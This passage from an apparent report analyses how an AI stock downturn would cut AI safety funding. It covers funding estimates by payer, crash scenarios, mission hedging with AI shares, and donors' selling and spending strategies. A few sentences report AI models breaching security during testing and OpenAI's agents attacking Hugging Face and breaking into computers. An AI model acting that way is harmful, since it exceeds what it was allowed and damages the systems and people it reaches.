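In June 2026, a House committee passed a bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately.

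AI Forge, a joint programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), pays universities to study how to understand and control AI systems. It has not published a total, but ten awards would cost $15 million. The European Commission's AI Office mainly enforces rules and promotes AI in Europe. The estimate excludes it because it has no research budget comparable to the British institute's.

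The £100 million for the British institute, $10 million for CAISSI and $15 million for AI Forge total about $160 million a year. This excludes the Alignment Project because companies and donors provide part of its funding, and including it would count some money twice.

Public research spending can rise in a slump. In 2009 the American stimulus law gave about $10 billion to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose regular budget was about $30 billion, and $3 billion to the National Science Foundation. Austerity came later. Automatic cuts took about 5 per cent from the NIH budget in 2013. Britain froze its core science budget at £4.6 billion a year in 2010 and kept it there for four years while inflation reduced its value.

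Safety agencies could follow the same path, with more money in the first year of a downturn and less in the fourth. But a 5 per cent cut from $160 million would be only $8 million, and political decisions unrelated to share prices could easily matter more. In July 2026, when AI shares were still rising, the White House's senior science adviser said that federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The estimate therefore assumes a pass-through of zero for governments.

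### The figures for each payer

| Payer | Funding a year | Plausible range | Pass-through, first year | Pass-through, third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $590 million | $95 million to $2.7 billion | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | $590 million | The same | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | $590 million | The same | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $930 million | $830 million to $1.03 billion | 0.5 | 1 |
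| Other donors | $670 million | $320 million to $770 million | 0.5 | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | $130 million to $250 million | 0 | 0 |
| Investors in safety start-ups | $150 million | $135 million to $180 million | 0.5 | 1 |
| Governments | $160 million | $90 million to $280 million | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **$3.93 billion** | **$2.0 billion to $10.5 billion** | | |

The company figures are the least certain. They are based on the mid-range guess for Anthropic, with the same spending assumed for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they exclude Meta and xAI. The companies' pass-through comes from Lucent's research cuts after 2000 and applies to the amount by which revenue falls short of plan. Pass-through values from 0.5 to 1.5 are plausible.

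The donors' figures come from Manifund's bulletin. The low end for other donors assumes that Longview and Macroscopic give no more than in 2025 and that Astralis stops at the $60 million it had raised by August. The other donors' pass-through could be as low as 0.4, as it was for large American foundations after 2008, or as high as 1.1, as it was for Packard's new grants. The OpenAI Foundation's pass-through is zero because it spends so little of its stake.

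Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan raised a combined $270 million in their latest completed rounds. If that money lasts 18 months to two years, they spend $135 million to $180 million a year. A start-up that raises money every two years has an even chance of needing a round in any given year, which gives a first-year pass-through of 0.5.

### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, shares in AI infrastructure stay at their 4 December 2026 prices while most AI companies hold up. Donors lose 12 per cent, as much as the Nasdaq had lost by then, and OpenAI's revenue stays 20 per cent below its plan.

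In the second scenario, all AI shares lose half their value for three years. Donors lose 40 per cent, as Open Philanthropy estimated it did in early 2022. Venture funding falls by 60 per cent, about as much as it did from 2021 to 2023. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue ends up 30 per cent below plan, a guess between OpenAI's present shortfall and the 44 per cent fall at Lucent. Alphabet's shortfall is only 10 per cent because it also has advertising income.

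In the third scenario, OpenAI fails while its rivals carry on. OpenAI's own safety spending and the OpenAI Foundation's grants both stop, so the pass-through for each is 1.

| Payer | Infrastructure shares fall | Loss a year | All AI shares halve | Loss a year | OpenAI fails | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | None | 30% | $142 million | 0% | None |
| OpenAI | 20% | $94 million | 30% | $142 million | 100% | $590 million |
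| Google DeepMind | 0% | None | 10% | $47 million | 0% | None |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 12% | $112 million | 40% | $372 million | 10% | $93 million |
| Other donors | 12% | $80 million | 40% | $268 million | 10% | $67 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 10% | None | 50% | None | 100% | $250 million |
| Start-up investors | 10% | $15 million | 60% | $90 million | 20% | $30 million |
| Governments | 0% | None | 0% | None | 0% | None |
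| **Total, third year** | | **$0.30 billion (8%)** | | **$1.06 billion (27%)** | | **$1.03 billion (26%)** |
| **Total, first year** | | **$0.20 billion (5%)** | | **$0.70 billion (18%)** | | **$0.94 billion (24%)** |

The percentages in the payers' rows show the assumed fall in wealth, revenue or venture funding. The losses beside them are for the third year.

A general slump and the failure of OpenAI would remove about the same amount of safety funding by the third year, but most of the loss from OpenAI's failure would come at once, so safety groups would have more time to adjust to a slump. Multi-year grants would give them still more time, because the donors' figures describe new grants, and payments on existing grants would continue.

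If Anthropic failed instead, the loss would be about $780 million, or 20 per cent, because the OpenAI Foundation would keep giving. The shares that Anthropic, its founders and its staff have set aside for public purposes would also become worthless, but the present total includes hardly any of that money.

Independent groups would fare worse in a downturn than the totals suggest, because they get little from the AI companies' own safety budgets and depend mainly on the other $2.16 billion. That funding would fall by about 10 per cent in the first scenario, 34 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. For comparison, the Future Fund had provided just under a quarter of the money from outside the companies when it closed in 2022.

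Still, even a deep slump would not undo all of 2026's growth in donor funding. In the second scenario, the listed donors would give about $1.2 billion, more than twice their 2025 total. A group that stayed at its 2025 size might be little affected, but one that tripled its staff in 2026 could face large layoffs.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time in the second scenario gives these third-year losses:

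| Assumption | Low value | Loss | High value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending at each company | $95 million | $0.78 billion (32%) | $2.7 billion | $2.26 billion (22%) |
| Companies' pass-through | 0.5 | $0.94 billion (24%) | 1.5 | $1.35 billion (34%) |
| Revenue shortfall | None at any company | $0.73 billion (19%) | 44% at Anthropic and OpenAI | $1.19 billion (30%) |
| Donors' pass-through | 0.4 | $0.68 billion (17%) | 1.1 | $1.12 billion (29%) |

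The dollar loss depends most on how much the companies now spend on safety, and it nearly triples between the low and high estimates of that spending. This spending also matters most if OpenAI fails, when the loss ranges from about $0.5 billion to $3.2 billion. The percentage loss changes much less, because higher company spending also raises the total. A company could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing what it spends on safety staff and computing.

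For independent groups, the donors' pass-through matters most. At a pass-through of 0.4, they would lose 16 per cent of their funding in the second scenario, and at 1.1 they would lose 37 per cent.

Governments would have to spend nearly eight times as much on AI safety as they do now to fill the $1.06 billion gap.

### Lower costs and easier hiring

The estimate is in dollars, but a dollar would buy more research in a slump. Suppose an independent group spends 70 per cent of its budget on salaries, 20 per cent on computing and 10 per cent on rent and other costs. If computing prices halve and salaries fall by 5 per cent, the same work costs 13.5 per cent less. A group that lost 34 per cent of its income could then do 76 per cent of its former work (0.66 ÷ 0.865), a reduction of 24 per cent.

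Computing prices would probably fall faster than pay. Cloud companies that had built too many data centres would compete for customers, while employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff. A group that had signed a long computing contract at the old price would benefit little. New recruits might accept lower pay, because AI companies pay partly in shares and their offers are worth less when share prices fall.

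If a frontier company failed, its experienced safety staff would also become available to other employers. If that company were OpenAI, and it had as many safety staff as the mid-range guess for Anthropic, about 320 people would need new jobs. Outside groups could employ all of them for about $95 million a year at $300,000 each, half the cost assumed for company staff. That is less than a tenth of what the listed donors would still be giving, so donors who acted quickly could keep many of them in the field. Replacing the computing power they had used would cost several times as much.

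However, donors would need to have the money ready, and groups would need to be able to take on that many people. Both are less likely in a general slump. Government institutes would then be in a better position to hire, because their budgets would be steady while the companies that usually outbid them for staff were cutting back. The British institute, with its extra £120 million, could gain the most. CAISSI could afford only about 17 people at $600,000 each, or about 34 at $300,000.

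### Money that was promised but not paid

The sum also counts money that has been announced but not yet paid. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reporting cited by Manifund. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts grant agreements, not payments. If OpenAI failed before the foundation had paid the rest, grantees with signed agreements could be left waiting for their money, as the Future Fund's grantees were.

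AI safety funding can also shrink without a market downturn. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for AI safety, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute paused its PhD fellowships this autumn to reassess them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one grant days after announcing it because it objected to the recipient's public statements. If these cuts had happened during a downturn, observers might have blamed falling share prices.

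The estimate leaves out donations that could offset part of the loss. If Anthropic's shares fell to $63, half their price on 4 December, its founders' pledges, its staff's gifts and the company's match would together be worth about $160 billion. If 5 per cent of that were paid out each year and 5 per cent of the grants went to safety, safety would receive $400 million a year, nearly two-fifths of the loss in the second scenario. Both percentages are guesses, and most of these shares cannot be sold until spring 2027.

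### How a crash could change opinion

According to the 2024 warning about Nvidia's shares, a crash would discredit people who had warned about powerful AI. Donors might then move money to causes that seemed more certain. If Moskovitz and Tuna moved a fifth of what they were still giving in the second scenario, safety groups would lose about another $110 million a year. These losses could outlast the slump, because donors might not return when share prices recovered.

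Evidence from 2026 suggests that public concern depends more on what AI systems do than on what AI shares are worth. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters in November's American elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But they voted on 3 November, before the worst of the sell-off, so the poll does not show how they would feel after a long slump. Some were probably worried about electricity bills or jobs, which would not necessarily lead to money for safety research.

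AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the extra funding to security breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. Two days before Britain announced the funding, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Treasury must have planned most of the package before the shutdowns, but the earlier breaches had been adding to the pressure for months.

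The cause of a crash would therefore affect how people saw the warnings. If AI systems stopped improving and customers abandoned them, warnings about much more powerful systems would be harder to defend. If credit tightened while AI agents kept breaking into computers, the warnings could look as sound as before, though donors would still have less money. Safety groups can partly protect themselves by basing their public case on documented incidents and test results, which would remain true after a crash, rather than on the industry's growth.

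## Whether safety donors should own AI shares

Donors can protect their grants from an AI market downturn by selling their AI shares beforehand. An economist and several writers in the effective altruism movement have suggested that some donors should own more of them instead. AI shares should rise when AI advances quickly, which may also be when safety research most needs money. This strategy of holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor wants to solve gets worse is called mission hedging.

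### Investing in the problem

Roth Tran introduced the term "mission hedging" in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). Foundations that object to a company usually sell its shares, or ignore the objection and invest for the best return. Roth Tran suggested that some should instead buy more of the shares than an ordinary investor would. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, might own tobacco shares so that it has more to spend if smoking increases.

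The argument holds only if a dollar does more good when the problem is bigger. That may be true because each further loss does more harm, as when developers destroy the last part of a species' habitat, or because some remedies work in proportion to the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades 1 per cent of smokers to quit, for example, helps twice as many people if twice as many people smoke.

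Roth Tran's model shows what a foundation gains by moving a little money from asset B to asset A:

gain = E[V] × E[r_A − r_B] + (β_A − β_B) × Cov(V, r_m − r_f) + Cov(V, ε_A − ε_B)

V is the good that one more dollar would do, which depends on how events turn out. The returns on the two assets are r_A and r_B, the return on the whole stock market is r_m, and the return on a safe asset is r_f. Beta (β) measures how strongly an asset moves with the market, and ε is the part of its return that the market does not explain. E is expected value, and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

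Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of ε, because it adds risk without adding return, but a donor may want some of it. If AI companies do unusually well in the years when safety money is most useful, the last term is positive and the donor should hold more of their shares than other investors do. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that this was "a specific strategy for specific foundations", meaning those that fight one activity.

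*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extended the idea to AI and other causes. In one example, a $1 million climate endowment can hold either oil shares or a diversified portfolio, and mild and severe warming are equally likely.

| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Profit from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
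| Years of healthy life gained per $1,000 | 10 | 100 | |
| Years gained with oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| Years gained with a diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The oil shares earn 30 per cent less on average but do 11 per cent more good, assuming money is ten times as useful under severe warming as under mild warming. They bring in $10,000 more in the severe case and $40,000 less in the mild one, so they do more good only if money is more than four times as useful in the severe case.

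### How much to hold

A formula for the best holding needs an assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value. The simplest is logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of a donor's money does the same amount of additional good. The donor's best wealth in each possible state of the world is then:

W_s = W_0 × (p_s × u_s ÷ q_s) ÷ ū

- W_s is the donor's wealth if state s occurs, and W_0 is the donor's wealth today.
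- p_s is the probability of state s.
- u_s is the usefulness of money in state s, meaning how much good a dollar does there compared with other states if the donor is equally rich in all of them.
- q_s is today's price of a claim that pays $1 if state s occurs and nothing otherwise.
- ū is the average usefulness, found by adding up p_s × u_s over all states.

Wealth in a state (W_s) is therefore proportional to the state's probability (p_s) times the usefulness of money there (u_s), divided by the price of a claim on that state (q_s). The last dollar spent on a state's claims buys 1 ÷ q_s of them, and each does good worth p_s × u_s ÷ W_s on average. If that dollar did more good in one state than in another, the donor could gain by moving money between them.

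Suppose that AI shares either double, with probability 1/3, or halve, with probability 2/3, and that cash earns nothing. A donor who buys $1 of shares with 50 cents of their own money and 50 cents of borrowed money has $1.50 in the boom and nothing in the bust after repaying the loan. A claim on $1 in the boom therefore costs 1/3 of a dollar, and a claim on $1 in the bust costs 2/3 of a dollar. These prices equal the probabilities, so the shares have no expected profit, and whether to own them depends only on how useful money would be in the boom and in the bust.

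If money is twice as useful in the boom as in the bust, ū is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. A donor with $100 million should aim for $150 million in the boom (100 × 2 ÷ 4/3) and $75 million in the bust (100 × 1 ÷ 4/3). Putting $50 million into shares and keeping the rest in cash gives those amounts.

| Usefulness of money in the boom compared with the bust | Best holding of AI shares | Wealth in the boom | Wealth in the bust | Holding 100% in shares, compared with all cash |
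|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −40% (a short position) | $60 million | $120 million | As bad as losing 34% of the money |
| Equal | 0% | $100 million | $100 million | As bad as losing 21% |
| Twice | 50% | $150 million | $75 million | No better or worse |
| Four times | 100% | $200 million | $50 million | As good as gaining 26% |

A short position is a bet that the price will fall. The donor borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return them.

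Putting everything in AI shares makes sense only if money is at least four times as useful in the boom as in the bust. A donor who thinks it is only twice as useful does no better fully invested than with no shares. Even the best holding for that donor, 50 per cent, is only as good as having 6 per cent more money in both the boom and the bust.

Expected returns are a separate reason to own shares. If the chance of a boom were 40 per cent and prices stayed the same, the shares' expected gain would be 10 per cent. An ordinary investor with logarithmic utility would then hold 20 per cent in AI shares, and the donor for whom money is twice as useful in a boom would hold 71 per cent. Only the difference is mission hedging. A donor who buys AI shares because the market seems to underrate AI is investing for profit and can be wrong like any other investor.

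### Whether AI shares track the need for safety money

Real shares follow AI progress much less closely than shares do in the example. Michael Dickens, who has written several essays on investing for donors, allowed for this in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*. In this model a donor chooses between a diversified portfolio and a hedge, which buys shares linked to the problem and bets against the wider market by the same amount. The best share of wealth to put in the hedge is:

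hedge share = ρ × σ_target ÷ (γ × σ_hedge)

Here ρ is the correlation between the hedge and the problem (from −1 to 1), σ_target is the volatility of the problem, σ_hedge is the volatility of the hedge, and γ is the donor's risk aversion, which equals 1 under logarithmic utility. For plausible values, Dickens suggested eventually putting 5 to 20 per cent of the portfolio in the hedge.

Dickens applied the model to AI in 2022, in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, and found that neither the volatility of AI progress nor its correlation with share returns favoured a large hedge. Estimates of volatility based on industry revenue, benchmark scores and forecasts averaged about 14 per cent a year. Dickens estimated the correlation by comparing the revenues and share returns of 66 industries from 1973 to 2013. The average correlation was 0.21, but it fell to 0.04 after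 subtracting whole-market movements, which is the relevant comparison for a hedge.

| Assumptions (hedge volatility 20%) | Hedge share if γ = 2 | Hedge share if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.04, AI volatility 14% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Correlation 0.2, AI volatility 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Correlation 0.5, AI volatility 20% | 25% | 50% |

Dickens treated 0.5 as roughly the highest correlation with AI progress a donor could hope for. A special contract that paid out when AI advanced might track progress better, but a bank would probably charge too much for it. Between 2008 and 2021, chip shares followed benchmark scores about as closely as the American market did, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.15.

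These data are weak evidence about 2026 because they contain only about one observation a year and end before ChatGPT appeared, when AI was a small part of most technology companies' business. AI progress now affects the sales of Nvidia and Anthropic much more directly, so the correlation is probably higher than 0.04.

The autumn sell-off nevertheless shows that AI share prices can fall sharply while AI progresses. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value even though its sales had doubled in a year. Prices can also stay high when AI looks more dangerous. The Nasdaq set a record in October, less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

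A reader of Hillebrandt's essay raised a related problem, that an AI scandal could push shares down just as it showed the need for safety work. Hillebrandt replied that investors would mostly ignore scandals that did not affect companies' ability to build better AI, as they had ignored deaths caused by self-driving cars. That seems right for small accidents, but one serious enough to bring strict regulation would hurt both the shares and the donors who relied on them.

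Anthropic's shares may be an especially poor hedge. If Anthropic does well, its founders and staff will have more to give, so safety funding will be less scarce. Anthropic also does more safety research than most of its rivals, and if it leads, it may do more of the easier work itself. Safety money could therefore be worth more when Anthropic fails and a less careful company wins. Holding shares in many AI companies avoids this problem and reduces the risk from any one of them. In Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, most returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt.

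A sudden leap in AI could bring the largest profits on AI shares too late for donors to use them well. Training a safety researcher takes years, so a donor whose fortune multiplied a few months before a catastrophe could do little with it. Donors might partly get around this by buying research from AI systems, paying for computing time instead of salaries. But nobody has shown that this works on a large scale, and computing time would probably be very expensive in such a boom.

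Dickens also modelled a donor whose money grows until very powerful AI arrives. In that model, faster progress leaves less time for the money to grow, and no plausible inputs favoured hedging. Overall, Dickens was 70 per cent confident that AI safety donors should not shift money towards mission hedging. The most robust result in the original model was that donors with most of their money in one old holding should first diversify, because diversifying improves returns for the same risk by more than a hedge would.

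Borrowing is important to this result because an investor can borrow to buy more of a diversified portfolio until it is as risky as a basket of AI shares, and its expected return is then higher than theirs. Donors who cannot borrow lack that advantage, and Dickens thought they should probably hedge. Foundations are often reluctant to borrow to invest, so this exception could cover many of them.

### Cheap hiring, steady grants and crowded holdings

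Mission hedging also fails if safety money is more useful in a bust, as it might be. Cheaper computing and lower pay could cut an independent group's costs by about 13.5 per cent, laid-off researchers would be easier to hire, and other donors would have less to give.

Suppose the danger from AI makes money twice as useful in a boom as in a slump. The 13.5 per cent saving from cheaper hiring in a slump lowers this ratio from 2 to 1.73, and the best holding of AI shares in the two-state example falls from 50 per cent to 39 per cent. If a shortage of other donors also made each dollar 1.5 times as useful in the slump, the ratio would be 1.15 and the best holding 10 per cent. If cheaper hiring also saved much more than 13.5 per cent, the donor would want a short position in AI shares.

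Supporters of mission hedging can reply that a crash caused by a real slowdown in AI gives researchers more time. But a donor cannot know what will cause the next crash, so owning AI shares has to make sense on average across the likely causes.

Grantees also need steady income. The donor in the example, who gives away a tenth of the fortune each year, would give $15 million a year after a boom and $7.5 million after a bust. A research group cannot double its staff and then halve it without losing most of what its people have learned. The donor can reduce this problem by hedging only with money not yet promised to grantees. If $30 million of the $100 million is already promised, the donor can keep it in cash, apply the 50 per cent rule to the other $70 million, and hold $35 million in AI shares.

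Donors who support the same groups should also count one another's holdings. Suppose five donors have $100 million each, and money is twice as useful in a boom. Together they should own $250 million of AI shares. If four of them each already have 60 per cent of their money in AI shares, or $240 million in total, the fifth should buy only $10 million. If the fifth followed the usual calculation for one donor and bought $50 million, the group would own $40 million too much.

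Several of the largest safety donors already own shares in Meta or Anthropic, so a new donor with money in property or bonds helps the field most by keeping it there. To coordinate, donors would need to tell one another roughly what they own, which few have done in public. A simple way to do some of this would be for a pooled fund to ask its donors what share of their wealth is in technology and publish only the average.

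### Owning the companies

Donors who own shares in AI companies profit when those companies grow, so they may become less willing to fund work that would slow that growth. Roth Tran noticed a similar risk among a foundation's staff, who might fight a company less hard if its share price supported their salaries. Some effective altruists compare a safety donor with AI shares to a climate donor with oil shares, and object that such a donor may come to prefer mild rules or think the danger is further away than it is.

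Moving the shares to a donor-advised fund stops the donor from profiting personally, but some conflict remains because the donor may still want more money to give. Roth Tran suggested that foundations worried about their reputation could use options, or buy shares in companies that are only related to the problem. Options leave the financial interest in place. Shares in a related company, such as one that supplies data centres with electricity, weaken that interest but probably also follow AI progress less closely.

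The main reply to the critics is that donors who avoid AI shares could miss large gains. Suppose AI companies grow from a tenth of the stock market's value to half of it while the total value of other companies stays the same. AI shares would rise ninefold and the whole market by 80 per cent, but a donor who owned only the other companies would gain nothing. Many safety donors also expect money to matter most in that kind of world. An ordinary index fund is a compromise, since it holds AI companies at their market weight without an extra bet on their success.

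Critics also worry that buying shares helps AI companies grow. Someone who buys a listed share usually pays another investor, not the company, although higher demand can raise the price and make it easier for the company to raise money later. Roth Tran cites a model by Heinkel and colleagues in which a boycott by environmentally minded investors made a polluting company adopt cleaner technology only if those investors would otherwise have accounted for at least 20 per cent of the investment in it. At the price of 4 December 2026, $1 billion of Anthropic shares would be about 0.05 per cent of the company.

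Buying new shares, unlike buying existing ones, gives money to the company. Hillebrandt warned that mission hedging can backfire outside efficient markets, for example when an investor gives a harmful start-up money it could not have found elsewhere. Donors who backed frontier companies early can argue that other investors would have provided the money instead. That is plausible for companies with famous founders, but nobody can test it.

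Whether to own AI shares also depends heavily on what the donor funds. Roth Tran contrasts research on carbon capture, which need not reduce oil companies' profits, with anti-smoking campaigns, which cut tobacco sales. Technical research that makes models more reliable is closer to carbon capture and may help AI companies sell more. A campaign to halt the training of larger models is closer to an anti-smoking campaign, and its supporters have more reason to worry about a donor who owns AI shares. Donors who fund such campaigns would do well to avoid investing in AI companies.

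### Selling down a holding

Even donors who accept mission hedging may own too many AI shares. In the two-state example, keeping 90 per cent of a fortune in them is right only if money is about 3.5 times as useful in the boom as in the other state. For donors who have no reason to believe this, the practical question is how to sell and what to buy instead.

What a donor buys in place of AI shares matters because technology shares tend to fall together. Someone with $100 million of Nvidia shares on 6 October 2026 had $52.5 million by 20 November. Moving half the money into a fund that followed the Nasdaq Composite would have left about $67 million, and moving half into cash would have left about $76 million. Bonds, or shares in other industries and countries, usually give better protection than a technology fund.

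Many donors sell in stages so that their proceeds don't depend on a single day's price. For example, a donor might sell a quarter of a $100 million holding every three months.

| Share price at each sale | Sell everything at once | Sell in four stages | Keep everything until the last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, $80, $60, $50 | $100 million | $72.5 million | $50 million |
| $100, $120, $140, $150 | $100 million | $127.5 million | $150 million |

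Selling in stages does not raise the expected proceeds, and the donor remains exposed until the last sale. Its main advantage is getting reluctant donors to start selling. The Packard Foundation's trustees, for example, waited to sell until after most of the crash. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff offered fewer shares for sale than investors wanted to buy. That choice had paid off well by December, but it made their giving depend even more on one company. A schedule agreed in advance removes the need to decide again every time the price moves.

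Tax, a common reason to keep old shares, is a weak reason when the donor intends to give the money away. Suppose an American donor has shares worth $1 million that cost almost nothing. At the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent, selling them would leave $762,000 to give, or less in states that also tax the gain. If the donor instead gives the shares to a public charity or a donor-advised fund, it can sell them tax-free and keep the full $1 million. A private foundation would pay 1.39 per cent of the gain, or about $13,900.

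The donor can usually also deduct the market value of listed shares held for more than a year, within annual limits that are tighter for gifts to a private foundation. Donors who give unlisted shares to a private foundation can generally deduct only what they paid for them, so many founders wait for a stock market listing before they give. Once a charity owns the shares, it has little tax reason to keep them. American state laws also generally require charities to diversify their endowments unless special circumstances justify a concentrated holding. A foundation could try to justify one as mission hedging, but it would need to show that the shares tend to gain value when the problem it works on gets worse.

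A donor who does not want to sell yet can limit losses with a collar, a pair of options on the same shares. The donor buys a put option, the right to sell at a set price, and pays for it by selling a call option, which gives someone else the right to buy at a higher price. In the two-state example, a put at $75 on a $100 share and a call at $150 are each worth $16.67, so the collar costs nothing. The holding is then worth $150 in the boom and $75 in the bust, the same as if the donor had moved half the money into cash.

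Mark Cuban, who sold his internet company to Yahoo for shares in 1999, used a collar to keep most of his fortune when Yahoo's price collapsed. Collars expire, though, and they become more expensive when investors are nervous, so a donor who waits for a crash to begin may have to give up much more of the possible gain. American tax law can also treat a very tight collar as a sale.

Company insiders have fewer choices. They may not trade on important information the public does not have, so many sell under plans written in advance. American directors and officers must generally wait at least 90 days after adopting such a plan before the first sale. People who control a company can usually sell no more than 1 per cent of its shares in any three months, or one week's average trading if that is more. At 1 per cent a quarter, selling a 5 per cent stake takes a year. Directors and officers may not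 short their own company's shares, and lock-ups such as Anthropic's usually rule out collars too.

Gifts are often the most flexible route for insiders, but a charity that receives an insider's shares can face the same sales limits for a while. Regulators have also warned that giving shares away while knowing about undisclosed bad news can break the law. Before the restrictions end, founders and staff can open a charitable account, agree on a sales schedule with its managers, and tell likely grantees how much of the money still depends on the share price.

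## How fast to spend and how much to keep in reserve

A donor who has sold AI shares still has to decide when to give the money away. Money kept for later can earn interest and pay for better projects, but it funds no research in the meantime and may come too late to matter.

### Patience and speed

Philip Trammell, an economist who worked at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, made the best-known case for donors to be patient. Most donors and governments care less about future people than about people alive today, so they spend sooner than someone who valued both equally. A patient donor can invest and let the others pay for today's best projects. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, a fortune doubles in about 14 years and grows more than elevenfold in 50. In Trammell's analysis, a patient donor may do best by giving nothing until the impatient donors have run down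 their money.

While a fund waits to spend, a government could confiscate it, later trustees could lose interest in its purpose, or a catastrophe could leave nobody to help. If each doubling of a year's grants does the same amount of extra good, the best plan each year is to spend a share of the fund equal to the chance that money will stop being useful before the next year. The expected investment return does not affect that share, because growth makes later grants larger but each extra dollar in them less valuable, and under this assumption the two effects cancel.

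A donor with $100 million who puts that chance at 2 per cent should therefore give $2 million a year. A donor with the same fortune who sees a 20 per cent chance each year that advanced AI will arrive, after which safety grants can change nothing, should give $20 million a year, even if both donors value future people equally.

Coefficient Giving argues for spending quickly on similar grounds. The head of its AI grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, citing rapid progress in AI abilities, coding agents, and the revenue growth of frontier companies. Research groups also need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks money is worth more to them now than in two years. It also sees a reason to spend a fixed sum on global health sooner, because a world that handles transformative AI safely could become rich enough to need much less aid.

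### How a crash changes the choice

Revenue growth is part of the evidence for short timelines, so a slump in AI revenue would weaken the case for spending quickly and shrink donors' fortunes. The table applies the spending rule to donors who each start with $100 million. It assumes that a real slowdown in AI cuts the hurried donor's yearly chance from 20 to 10 per cent.

| Donor | Grants before a crash | After AI shares halve because interest rates rose | After AI shares halve because AI slowed down |
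|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (2%), all in AI shares | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hurried (20%), all in AI shares | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Hurried (20%), all in cash | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million |

The hurried donor with AI shares cuts grants by 75 per cent after losing 50 per cent of the fortune, a pass-through of 1.5. The cut would be sensible for the donor, because slower progress leaves more years to spend what remains, but grantees would still lose most of their income at once. Groups with hurried donors would therefore lose more from an AI slowdown than from higher interest rates, even if share prices fell equally far.

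A donor can also give the money now, or sell the shares and keep the cash to give later. The next table shows how much research $10 million would buy, measured at today's prices, if a slump made research 13.5 per cent cheaper and a boom left its cost unchanged.

| What the donor does | AI shares halve | AI shares double | Advanced AI arrives before the donor gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives and the group spends it now | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
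| Waits in cash | $11.6 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Waits in AI shares | $5.8 million | $20 million | Nothing |

Fear of a crash is thus a reason to sell AI shares, but only a weak reason to delay grants. Even a donor certain of a slump next year would gain by holding cash and waiting only if the chance of the grant coming too late were below 13.5 per cent. A donor can also give now and let the recipient keep part of the grant in cash. The recipient would then benefit from any fall in prices and could decide when to spend.

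### The 2025 argument for giving early

In December 2025, an argument circulated among effective altruists for giving unusually large sums right away, even from savings. Many Anthropic employees were sympathetic to the movement, and at the $300 billion valuation then under discussion, they might soon give billions, leaving charities with more money than they could use well.

In the argument's example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a small donor has $200,000. If the small donor gives it all now, the charity receives $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If the donor splits it evenly, the charity receives $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9 per cent to the charity's income if given this year but only 1 per cent if given next year. Smoother funding helps because a charity that has already hired and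 trained people can make better use of the larger sum when it comes.

Under the same assumption about doublings, the best plan is to make the charity's income as equal as possible in the two years, even if the expected gifts shrink.

| Other donors' gifts next year | Best use of the $200,000 |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Give it all this year |
| $1.2 million | Give it all this year |
| $1 million | Give half each year |
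| $0.8 million or less | Give it all next year |

The advice would stay the same even if next year's gifts fell 88 per cent short of the forecast, but it is more sensitive to delay. If the forecast $10 million came a year late, and other donors gave $1 million in each of the first two years, the small donor should split the $200,000 between those two years.

Uncertainty about future gifts can also justify keeping a reserve. Suppose next year's gifts are equally likely to be $10 million or $0.5 million. The average, $5.25 million, is five times this year's income, yet the best plan is to give about $112,000 now and keep $88,000 in cash, because a dollar is so valuable in the bad case. Giving everything now is best only if the chance of the bad case is below about 39 per cent. The 2024 warning put the chance of Nvidia's shares halving within a year at about 15 per cent, and donors usually cut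 grants by less than they lose. Most donors who accept the example should therefore still give early.

The forecast has done well so far. The median date for Anthropic's listing on a prediction market was June 2027, and the company listed seven months earlier at about five times the valuation used in the argument. But the limits on share sales will delay many staff gifts until at least spring 2027.

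Critics doubted that Anthropic's staff would give as much as they had once intended, since few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall. The argument for spending quickly also depends on the cause. A donor who supports campaigns to halt AI development has little reason to hurry because of expected donations from Anthropic's staff, who will probably fund few such campaigns.

### What the large funders are doing

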